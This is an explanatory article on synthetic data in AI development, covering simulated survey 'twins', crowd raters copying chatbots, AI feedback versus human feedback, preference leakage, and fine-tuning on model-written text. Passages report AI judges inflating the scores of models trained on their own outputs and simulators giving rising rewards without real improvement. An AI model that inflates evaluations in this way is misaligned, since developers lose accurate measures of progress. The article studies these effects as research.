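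Twins can do well when the question is close to the information they already have. Tigre and Souto analyzed twins from Twin-2K-500 that decided whether to buy 40 grocery products at given prices. The twins would have bought in 43.1% of cases and their human counterparts in 44.1%, and their answers had a correlation of 0.86. On the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler one that includes it, the correlation was only about 0.39.

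Tigre and Souto also report that the grocery answers matched much less well when a company wanted to target high-income or young shoppers. This is hard to interpret because their breakdown of the same data by age and income shows a good match in every group. A company planning to target one segment should check the twins against real people from that segment.

### Richer records and newer models

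A better model may not improve on the Columbia results. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, as well as a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the Twin-2K-500 data. The best correlation, 0.232, came from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

The personal data may be the tighter limit. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional prediction program separately for each outcome, using the same 500 earlier answers plus up to 650 real people's answers to the new question, but its correlation still stayed below 0.29. However, the program needed about 180 human answers to each new question to match the correlation the twins achieved with none.

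Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, make the best case for twins so far. They built twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey, using up to 766 answers per person and three small open models. On 183 held-back questions, the best accuracy was 0.788, and the best correlation was 0.59, three times that in the Columbia study. With one of the models, adding personal information raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the Columbia study. Two of the three models also gave answers that varied about as much as people's did, so the distortions were not universal.

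Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann picked the held-back questions at random from the same survey. Only about seven concerned attitudes, values or personality, while about two-thirds concerned migration, housing, work or income, which a person's other answers often narrow down. Someone who has reported paying rent, for example, is unlikely to own the home. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, which is closer to what a company does when it tests a new product. Kinzinger and Hartmann acknowledge that their survey had no comparable questions about brands or product choices. Their result is more relevant to a company filling gaps in an existing customer survey.

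Rewriting a customer's answers can also remove useful information. In the same study, two of the three models were 6 to 7 percentage points more accurate when given the original questions and answers instead of a model-written summary. One woman chose the lowest of six points for how annoyed she gets when others take attention away from her. The summary said that she does not get annoyed, which lost the degree of her answer, much as a polished review can lose the strength of a complaint.

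Other tests from 2026 mostly confirm the limits:

- *Personalized prediction.* In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), models including GPT-5 and Grok-4-Fast predicted how people would rate messages. Personal data raised the share of exact matches from about 30% to the low-to-mid 40s.
- *Personality.* *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that many models stayed close to what they would answer for anyone, and that GPT-4 was the most convincing exception.
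- *Whole samples.* In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), two ways of generating survey samples with GPT-5.4 both produced answers that differed meaningfully from people's.
- *A simpler alternative.* *Plausible but Not Valid* compares 37 language models with a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method that imitates the spread of real answers and the correlations between them. The copula scored 0.82 for realism and the best language model 0.70.

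The copula has to learn from real answers to the same questions, so it can't replace a survey about a new product. But if a company already has such answers and only wants more data that look like them, it may not need a language model. Stronger models have come out since, but they won't necessarily imitate customers better. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, which found that training a basic model to be an assistant makes its behavior less like people's.

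Maier and colleagues suggest using simulated shoppers to screen early ideas and saving human panels for the most promising ones. This fits the evidence, since screening requires only a ranking. But if people never see the ideas the model rejects, the company can't find out which of them customers would have liked, and those are likely to be the unusual ones. The company could include a few rejected ideas, chosen at random, in every human test. The answers would show how often the model is wrong, and the company could also use them to correct the synthetic results statistically.

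## Preference data for chatbots when raters or labels are artificial

Chatbot developers can lose information about human preferences even when they set out to collect it. A paid rater may copy a chatbot's choice, or the developer may have a model choose instead. If all the candidate answers are alike, even an honest rater can't show a preference for something different. In an early comparison, people liked chatbots trained on AI feedback about as much as those trained on human choices. This suggests that AI feedback can reflect what people want on average, but preferences that differ from the average are easier to lose.

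### Raters who use a chatbot

Most evidence about raters comes from writing tasks. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an early test in which Mechanical Turk workers summarized texts. The researchers recorded keystrokes and trained a program to recognize model-written summaries. They estimated that workers had used a model for 33–46% of the summaries.

A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the rate of model use at around 30% when workers received no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use a model, or disabling copy and paste to make it harder, cut the rate by about half. But summaries from workers asked not to use a model contained fewer of the keywords that carry essential information. A developer who judged the data only by the quality of each summary might therefore prefer the set with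 more model-written text.

Later figures vary with the method. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used models for open-ended questions. In Xu and Malkin's drone survey, fewer than 10% of Prolific participants showed signs of using them. The first figure relies on self-reports and the second on what the researchers could detect in one survey, so they don't necessarily conflict.

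Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had found model-written answers, 28 had noticed a typical AI writing style and 28 had noticed unusually fast completion. Only five had used a detector. (Nine of the 155 researchers who completed this survey admitted to using generative AI for part of it.)

When raters compare a pair of responses, they can paste both into a chatbot and click on the one it picks. Writing style can't reveal this, because the rater's whole answer is "A" or "B". Fast completion may still identify some of these raters, but others will wait before they click. None of these studies measured how often raters use chatbots to judge preference pairs, so the figures for writing tasks are only a rough guide.

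### Scoring raters without knowing the right answers

If several raters copy the same chatbot, they will agree with one another more than honest raters do, so a developer can't find them by checking who disagrees with everyone else. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a score that counts only the agreement that copying a chatbot can't explain.

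The developer first has a popular model label the pairs, then groups the pairs by the model's choice. Within each group, the score compares a rater's answers with a colleague's:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{same answer on the same pair}) - P(\text{same answer on two different pairs})$$

Among the pairs for which the model chose answer A, a rater who copies the model always says "A". That rater is as likely to match a colleague's answer on the same pair as on another of these pairs, so the score is zero. An honest rater responds to what is in each pair, and so agrees with an honest colleague more often when both have seen the same one.

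Suppose most people agree with the model on 60% of these pairs and disagree on 40%, and a typical honest rater sides with the majority 80% of the time. The formula gives these results when the colleague is a typical honest rater:

| Rater | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement on different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, typical tastes | 68% | 51% | +0.17 |
| Copies the model | 56% | 56% | 0 |
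| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Honest, opposite tastes | 32% | 49% | −0.17 |

The last row shows a danger of using this method on preference data. The method assumes that all raters are trying to report the same underlying answer, so an honest person with unusual tastes can score lower than someone who copies a chatbot. A developer who removed the lowest scorers would lose these honest raters first. A strongly negative score can at least be recognized as a sign of real but different preferences, but someone whose tastes are unrelated to the majority's would score about zero, the same as someone who copies a chatbot.

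Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective human labels and five models, then added simulated cheaters. Their score was the most robust of the methods they compared when the crowd was mixed. It can detect raters who copy or guess on some pairs, but it may miss those who form their own opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's. How well it works also depends on how closely the developer's model resembles the one the raters use.

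### Letting a model choose

With AI feedback, the developer openly uses a model in place of human raters. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made the first direct comparison of the results of AI and human feedback. Their labeling model, Google's PaLM 2 Large, received instructions, a text and two candidate responses. In some versions, it wrote out its reasoning before choosing between them.

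The researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2", such as 60% and 40%, rather than only its choice. Models sometimes favor a response because of its position, so the researchers asked again with the order reversed and averaged the two results. They then trained a reward model on these probabilities and used it to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2. For comparison, they trained another copy on human labels.

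People then judged the results. The "starting model" is the small model before either kind of feedback:

| People's judgments | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

People preferred the model trained on AI feedback over the one trained on human feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Neither figure differed significantly from an even split. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two kinds of labels did not improve on human labels alone, at least with the method they used.

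These are strong results for a method without human raters. As with simulated shoppers that rank products, the method can do well just by estimating accurately what people like on average. But an even split can also come from two groups with strong and opposite preferences, and a company that serves both needs to know that they disagree.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

People make mistakes when they compare answers, and so do models. Averaging removes human mistakes more easily if they are scattered. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) expresses the difference in two formulas:

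$$R_{\text{human}}(x) = R^*(x) + \varepsilon \qquad\qquad R_{\text{AI}}(x) = R^*(x) + \delta(x)$$

Here $R^*$ is the true value of an answer $x$. The human error $\varepsilon$ is random and averages to zero. The AI error $\delta(x)$ is a systematic bias, for example toward long or confident answers, that recurs whenever the model rates the same kind of answer.

Suppose 60% of a shop's customers prefer short replies from its chatbot. If human raters accidentally click the wrong reply 10% of the time, short replies win 58% of comparisons. The mistakes make the preference look weaker but don't reverse it. Now suppose the shop replaces the raters with a model that favors long replies and picks the short one only 45% of the time. With 100 labels, chance alone could shift the result by about five percentage points, and the shop might notice that the answer is uncertain. With 10,000 labels, that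 margin shrinks to about half a point, and the shop becomes confident that its customers prefer long replies when most prefer short ones.

Neither human nor AI feedback fully fits its usual description, which *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) sums up as "high-noise, low-bias" for human feedback and "low-noise, high-bias" for AI feedback. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) reports that AI judges contradict themselves in 5–9% of evaluations by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The paper attributes these cycles mainly to random error.

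Human errors can also be consistent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions can lean the same way on the same kinds of question. In its example, the chance that raters prefer one answer moves from 50% to 53%. A shift that small is hard to see in a single pair, but a reward model can learn it if it recurs across thousands of pairs. A company that hires all its raters through one agency, with one set of instructions, might therefore get consistent errors from human raters too.

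Could a developer cancel out the leanings of AI judges by using several? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The models had to decide how one statement relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. Kohli then used a standard formula to calculate how many independent judges the panel was worth:

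$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

In this formula, $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the questions.

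The formula also implies that, at this level of correlation, adding more judges could never make the panel worth more than about 2.6 independent judges. A separate test on preference pairs gave 2.0. Kohli lists higher figures for people, between 4.0 and 5.8, so human errors overlap too, though apparently less. A developer who suspects that an AI judge is biased would therefore learn more from a modest number of human judgments than from several more models.

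### Preference leakage

An AI judge can also inflate a model's score because the judge is related to whatever generated that model's training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this preference leakage in their paper *Preference Leakage*. The trained model picks up the generator's style and format, and a related judge tends to favor the same features.

To measure this, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the large models judge the students against one another. For the students of models $i$ and $j$, the leakage score is

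$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - \bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right)$$

where $W_{ii}$ is the share of comparisons that judge $i$ awards to its own student and $\bar{W}_i$ is the average share that the two judges award to that student. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

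The students of GPT-4o and Gemini, both built on the small model Mistral 7B, had an average score of 23.6% on two collections of test questions. If the bias were the same on both sides, each judge would award its own student about 62% of the wins. With these students, leakage fell as the relationship became more distant:

| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
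|---|---|
| It is the same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage was close to zero between the students of GPT-4o and Llama. It was also smaller when the large models supplied only labels rather than whole answers, which is the case that matters most for AI feedback. Li and colleagues trained a student on human-written answers and then on preference pairs that GPT-4o or Gemini had labeled, and the leakage score was 5.2%. This is one test with one small student, but it suggests that labels alone transmit some of a judge's preferences and that whole answers transmit much more.

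The judges did not seem to recognize their students, doing about as well as random guessing when asked to identify them. A program trained for the purpose identified the right student 82% of the time. In a later test, having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style cut leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was strongest on subjective questions, such as writing tasks, and weakest on mathematics.

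Suppose the lunchbox shop trains its support chatbot on labels from one model and then uses that model to test the result. Some of the measured improvement may only reflect that model's preferences, and customers may notice no improvement. In tests by Li and colleagues, neither telling the judge model to avoid bias nor paraphrasing the answers helped. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples worked best and reduced their measure of the bias from 17.8 to 7.3. That measure compares the judge's errors with human verdicts, so the researchers still needed people to check whether the correction had worked.

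### Answers that are too alike to choose between

Human raters with no access to a chatbot would solve the problems described so far, but they can choose only from the answers they see. In most preference data, models write those answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that the answers are often too similar to show how people's preferences differ.

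One example is a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. Suppose 40% of users want the religious reply, but a model writes one only once in 25 attempts. A set of four independent replies then includes a religious one just 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, users who want one have to pick the secular reply they dislike least. As a result, users choose religious replies only 6% of the time. They label honestly, but most of their labels show only which secular reply they prefer.

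To see how much this happens in practice, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests such as travel advice, participants chose among a standard answer from Llama 3.3 and three answers the researchers had selected to express different values. One contrast was between secular and traditional values. The other was between "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy, and "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security.

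People's preferences varied widely within every country, but when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values. The researchers calculated that the models' answers fit only 41% of participants' preferences. This may overstate the mismatch. The main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant chose the standard Llama answer, so people who were happy with what models normally write would have counted less.

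Using more models or more randomness doesn't solve the problem. PRISM, the collection with the question about the South African president, contains answers from 21 models, but the answers mostly reflect the same default values. Choosing words more randomly changes the wording but doesn't reliably change the values.

As a remedy, the researchers have one model write all four answers together and instruct it to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. With ordinary sampling, a set of four answers included one with traditional values 15% of the time and one with survival values 30% of the time. The new method raised these figures to 60% and 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither kind of values. The models could evidently write such answers but rarely did so by default.

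The wider choice also made preferences easier to learn. When the researchers trained models toward each of the four values using ordinary candidates, the trained models beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. With the more varied candidates, they won about 70–90% of the time. However, GPT-4o both labeled the training pairs and judged the results. The researchers deliberately used one judge throughout to isolate the effect of the candidates, so the experiment shows that the new pairs contain differences a model can learn, but not that people with those values would be happier with the trained chatbots.

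The researchers then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public data set of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where raters disagree. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, which provides some of the information that a label alone leaves out.

A company could copy this design on a small scale, but the model is unlikely to produce every answer customers might want. Asked for diverse replies about the broken lunchbox, a model might offer an apology, a refund and a repair guide. If customers mostly want a spare hinge by post, comparing those replies won't reveal it. The company could capture that preference by letting raters write in a missing answer or by including replies from experienced support staff.

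### Reward models where people disagree

Even when the data contain disagreement, the reward model may handle it badly. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, and 25 human choices for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared these with the scores of six leading reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. The scores followed the average human rating less closely where raters disagreed and where they rated the answers about equally good.

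Part of this drop would occur with any predictor. Answers with nearly equal ratings leave little difference to predict, and an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the raters disagree. A second group of 25 people would also predict those averages less well, so comparing the models with such a group, as Maier and colleagues did for simulated shoppers, would show how much of the drop is due to the models.

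The result still matters because training can turn a small gap in scores into a large difference in behavior. Liu and colleagues give the formula for the model that RLHF aims to produce:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the chance of answer $y$ before this training, $r(y)$ is its reward score, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Suppose people like two answers equally, the earlier model gave each half the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores one of them 0.4 higher. The trained model then gives the higher-scoring answer 60% of the time if $\tau$ is 1, and 98% of the time if $\tau$ is 0.1.

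The same thing happens without any mistakes when 60% of people prefer short replies and 40% prefer long ones, because the fitted reward gap is again about 0.4. With the weaker penalty, the 40% would almost never get a long reply, and a more accurate reward model would not help them.

*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for its claim that different models give strikingly similar answers. In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, challenged three parts of that case:

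- *The main example.* Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time from 25 models formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant idea and many rare ones. In their own sample of 750 answers, 80.5% used the river, and 13.6% used the weaver.
- *The comparison.* The original paper compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with different ideas often exceed the paper's similarity threshold if they respond to the same request. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this.
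- *The remedy.* Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that rewording the prompt makes answers more varied by several measures, although it did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

The critique does not test the findings about reward models and disagreement. It also does not affect the findings of the Community Alignment survey, which classified answers by the values they expressed and compared them with real people's choices. The survey's remedy is itself a reworded prompt.

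Neither side of the dispute has a set of human answers to the same requests, which would show how varied people's own metaphors are. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such a set from online workers in a small pilot. They suspected that models had written most of the submissions, and left the pilot out of their results.

### Written principles instead of averaged ratings

A developer can write down the values a chatbot should have instead of having it learn them from people's choices between answers. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022 that Liu and colleagues describe, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and the developer trains it on the revisions. The model then writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge labels the better one in each pair. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models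 relies more on explaining why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

Written principles can probably express some values better than averaged ratings can. Suppose a customer asks a lunchbox shop's chatbot whether the box is reliable. Raters who have never owned one may prefer a cheerful reply to one that mentions the faulty hinge. More such ratings would only confirm that preference, whereas a principle that the chatbot must disclose known faults would require it to mention the hinge. Principles can also protect a minority whose preferences the average would override, and they can set priorities between aims. Anthropic's constitution, for example, generally places safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness. Customers and critics can read published principles and object to them, which is hard to do with a reward model's scores.

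Human ratings also have flaws that a company may not want to copy. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that systematic biases and context shape the preferences people express, and that developers should not pass these effects on to chatbots without thought. It proposes interpreting a label differently during training when a model detects signs of bias in it. But the paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism when a model overrules what people have explicitly said they prefer. For example, a model might treat a rater's preference for a blunt answer as a mistake when the rater simply likes blunt answers.

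Written principles still depend on human judgment, but from different people. The company's staff choose the principles or decide whom to consult about them. An AI judge then decides what "helpful" or "respectful" means when comparing two replies, and its interpretation reflects the texts and human feedback used to train it. If the judge favors long answers, it may rate the longer reply as more helpful under almost any wording of the principle. The consistent errors of AI feedback enter through this interpretation, even when the principle itself looks neutral.

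Developers also can't learn anything new about customers from principles. "Be considerate to people who are grieving" doesn't show how many users would welcome a religious reply, nor does "resolve complaints fairly" show that people want a spare hinge. Ratings can show such things if the candidates include the right answers. Liu and colleagues ask whether a developer should aim for the average preference, the preferences of particular groups, those of each individual, or a compromise acceptable to all, a question that arises with either approach. Developers who average ratings make this choice without anyone having to discuss it, while a written text can at least make the choice explicit.

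A company can use principles for what the chatbot owes every customer, such as honesty about faults, and human choices for matters of taste. It should also ask customers from different groups to judge some of the pairs that the AI judge has labeled. If one group keeps disagreeing with the labels, the company can check whether the principle is flawed or the AI judge misread it. The same human judgments can help correct the remaining AI labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports better results from a statistical correction than from mixing the two kinds of label.

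## Fine-tuning on other models' text, and filters that recover part of the loss

Companies also fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further on examples of the text they want it to write. If another model wrote the examples, the trained model usually does worse than it would if people had written them. Filtering for the better or more human-looking examples recovers part of the loss. People's choices among model-written texts can also improve a model, because the choices add information that the texts lack.

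### Learning to translate from people and from models

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Regurgitative Training*, measured the loss in German-to-English translation. They fine-tuned four copies of GPT-3.5 on the same 5,000 German sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament. One copy was trained on the official human translations, and the other three on translations by GPT-3.5 itself, GPT-4 and Llama 2, respectively. They then tested every copy on 10,000 other sentences.

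They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of a translation matches a human one:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\{1, e^{1-r/c}\} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the translation's $n$-word sequences that also appear in the human version, and the weights $w_n$ add up to one. The first factor lowers the score when the translation's length $c$ is less than the human version's length $r$. Suppose the human version is "The hinge broke after one week" and a model writes "The hinge broke after a week". Five of the model's six words match, and so do three of its five two-word sequences. If we count only single words and two-word sequences, with equal weights, the score is $\sqrt{5/6 \times 3/5}$, or 0.71, although the meaning is the same.

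Fine-tuning on human translations clearly improved GPT-3.5. Its own translations made no significant difference, GPT-4's helped slightly, and Llama 2's made it worse. The three models' translations ranked in the same order by quality, scoring 0.345 for GPT-4, 0.343 for GPT-3.5 and 0.242 for Llama 2. GPT-3.5 still did not improve when it was trained on 100,000 sentences of its own translations instead of 5,000.

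We would expect this from the data processing inequality, since GPT-3.5's translations contain no information about the Parliament's translators that GPT-3.5 didn't already have. But BLEU may exaggerate the loss of accuracy. The test sentences came from the same proceedings, so a model could raise its score by learning the translators' favorite phrases without making fewer mistakes. A company might still value that gain if it wants text in its house style.

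Zhang and colleagues also trained two small translation models from scratch, a weaker one on 50,000 sentence pairs and a stronger one on 500,000. For about the first 190,000 additional sentences, the weaker model improved faster with the stronger model's translations than with human ones, perhaps because model translations are more regular and easier to learn from. After about 300,000, progress leveled off and human translations gave better results.

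In another test, they mixed human translations with the weaker model's own. The weaker model's performance fell as the synthetic share rose, and even a small share did some harm. The same trend was less clear in the stronger model. Human data also gave better results in a question-answering task, where the stronger model's answers gave the weaker one no early advantage.

### Errors and a narrower vocabulary

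To find out why model translations were less useful, Zhang and colleagues compared the four sets of 5,000 translations. They counted the different words in each set. They also counted how often a word in the human translation had neither a match nor a synonym in the model's version:

| | Human | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 14,604 | 13,690 | 13,731 | 13,081 |
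| Human words without a match or synonym | – | 21,836 | 21,619 | 27,962 |

The GPT models used about 6% fewer different words than the human translators, and Llama 2 used about 10% fewer. The hotel reviews lost far more variety, presumably because a translator has to follow the German sentence, while a model writing a review from a few scores can reuse stock phrases.

Zhang and colleagues treat the unmatched words as probable errors, but even GPT-4 had more than four per sentence, and many of these were probably acceptable rewordings. Llama 2 had both the most unmatched words and the smallest vocabulary, so its poor results don't show which did more harm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for both causes is only suggestive.

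### Three remedies

The researchers tried three ways of getting more out of the synthetic translations:

- *Choosing high-quality output.* They trained a program to predict a translation's BLEU score and gave GPT-3.5 the translations with the highest predictions first. For the small models, they used the translations that the model itself was most confident about.
- *Mixing several models.* They combined translations from two models to increase variety.
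- *Preferring human-like text.* They trained a detector to distinguish human from model translations, then started with the model translations that it rated most human.

| Remedy | Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 | Small models trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| High quality first | Small gains with all three sources | Helped the weaker model, with no consistent gain for the stronger |
| Mixing models | GPT-3.5 plus GPT-4 did as well as GPT-4 alone; GPT-4 plus Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 alone | Two equally good sources matched human data |
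| Human-like first | Helped with Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but not with GPT-4 | Helped both; the stronger model kept pace with human data for over 20 batches of 10,000 |

None of the remedies brought GPT-3.5 up to the level it reached with human translations, but the small models sometimes caught up. Zhang and colleagues trained them on a mixture of translations from the stronger model and GPT-3.5, which were almost equally good by BLEU. The small models did as well as they had with human translations, and better when the mixture was twice as large. This is the best evidence that variety matters as well as accuracy, although the mixture also gave the small models access to what GPT-3.5 had learned from far more text.

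The filters also needed a lot of human data. The program that predicted quality learned from model translations of sentences drawn from a pool of 150,000, each with a human translation for comparison. The pool had 30 times as many human translations as the 5,000 that GPT-3.5 would otherwise have learned from. A company with that many could train on them directly, but building a filter makes sense if the company can reuse it on a much larger amount of text that has no human version.

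A filter would be harder to build for reviews, because there is no correct review to compare a generated one with. A business could train a program to select fluent, detailed lunchbox reviews, but the program couldn't check whether the customer's hinge had really broken.

### Synthetic ideas and human judgment

Zhang and colleagues point out that reviews reflect people's needs and value judgments, which generated text may reflect less. Their translation and question-answering experiments could not test this, since answers in both tasks are largely right or wrong. The later version of *Regurgitative Training*, published in *Management Science*, adds an experiment in which models generate ideas and people judge them. The researchers fine-tuned a model on human preferences among model-written ideas, and its ideas improved.

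In this experiment, people judged synthetic text, and their choices are the external signal $S$ in the extended inequality. A parent who picks the better of two lunchbox ideas provides at most one bit of information, and one who picks the best of eight provides at most three. A written complaint provides much more, but even these choices carry information about what the parent wants, which the model could not have generated. In the translation experiments, GPT-3.5 learned to copy model-written text, and nobody indicated which translations were better.

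The two experiments also differ in the task and the training method, so the human judgments may not explain the whole difference in results. A direct test would compare a model trained on human choices with one trained on an AI judge's choices among the same ideas.

As with chatbot answers, people can choose only among the ideas they see. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) report that ideas from separate sessions with a language model are less varied than ideas from separate people. One reason they give is that different people know different things, while every session draws on the same combined knowledge. The other is that models, like people, get stuck on their early ideas.

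*Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) avoids part of this problem by using more than 200,000 human responses and ratings from over 30 creativity tests. Small models trained on this data with a method that rewards creativity produced more novel, varied and surprising output than GPT-4o, while quality stayed high. Because people supplied both the responses and the ratings, this result doesn't show how much the human ratings contribute by themselves.

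### Simulated users trained on real and synthetic replies

Developers also train user simulators, models that imitate users so that companies can test products or train chatbots without recruiting people. Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, describe a month spent trying to build one from synthetic data. When they asked a model to comment on a Reddit post about whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives, it gave a balanced answer. With a better prompt, it took a side, but for much the same reasons each time. Real users mocked the post or objected that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have.

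They then trained one simulator on 10,000 synthetic replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same algorithm and computing power. The algorithm rewarded each simulator for writing replies close in meaning to those in its training data. The reward rose steadily on synthetic data but barely moved on real data. A developer who saw only the synthetic results would have thought the method worked.

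To explain the difference, Wu and Khatua measured how predictable the replies were to Qwen3-8B, a model that had not seen either set. They used the average log probability of a reply's tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes one at a time:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The average log-probability is −0.7 if Qwen gives every token a 50% chance given the preceding text, and −3.0 if it gives every token a 5% chance. GPT-4o-mini's replies were highly predictable to Qwen and fell in the same narrow range as Qwen's own, although the two models come from different companies. Human replies were less predictable and covered a much wider range.

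Wu and Khatua connect this to the hypothesis that neural networks trained on enough data converge on similar representations of the world. On this view, a simulator trained on any model's replies mostly learns to stay in a region that language models already share. The measurements support the claim about predictability for these two models but don't test the broader hypothesis. Wu and Khatua limit their conclusion to their own case and suggest that varying the prompts, or starting from a small amount of real data, might produce better synthetic replies.

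Another possible reason the reward stayed flat on real data is that it had little room to rise, since even a perfect simulator could not reproduce the exact reply that one person happened to write. Real data alone also didn't produce a good simulator here, so *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) changed the training method as well. Its simulator describes a user's likely state of mind, such as stance and emotion, and training rewards it when the description fits the real reply.

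On a benchmark of 216,000 real responses from 26,000 people, HumanLM scored 16% higher on average than the best alternative. For Amazon book reviews, its score rose from 13.6 to 18.5. These are still low on a scale of 0 to 100, and a language model did the scoring. In a separate test, 111 people replied to a Reddit post and then rated simulated versions of their replies. About 56% found HumanLM's version at least mostly similar to their own, compared with 45% for the best alternative.

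Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether real people benefit when a chatbot is trained with a more realistic user simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, they trained copies of a small assistant in conversation with different simulators. One simulator was a model told to role-play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58%.

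The role-player had given its assistant increasingly high rewards during training, so Wu and Khatua's warning about misleading progress applies here too. Using larger role-playing models did not help, but when Suh and colleagues more than doubled the size of the fine-tuned simulator, the win rate of the assistant trained with it rose from 68% to 75% on a benchmark of real requests. The benefit of real messages was greatest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or coding.

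AI judges supplied all the rewards in this experiment, so humans contributed only to how the simulated users wrote. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) shows that this can affect whether the assistant succeeds. The assistant has an easy task when a simulated user based on GPT-4o states its request directly, but it fails when a simulator trained on real messages phrases the same request less directly. Similarly, a lunchbox customer may write "won't shut anymore, great" instead of reporting a faulty hinge.

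### Sampling likely human text more often

A company that collects text from the web usually doesn't know which parts a model wrote. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, propose a filter for this situation. They train a detector to estimate the probability $q_i$ that a model wrote text $i$, then draw training texts at random with these weights:

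$$w_i = \frac{(1-q_i)^b}{\sum_j (1-q_j)^b}$$

Text that looks human gets a higher weight, and a larger $b$ strengthens the preference. If two reviews have machine probabilities of 20% and 80%, the method picks the first four times as often when $b$ is 1 and 16 times as often when $b$ is 2. A human review that is mistaken for machine text can still be selected. Each text can be selected at most ten times, so a few texts can't dominate the sample.

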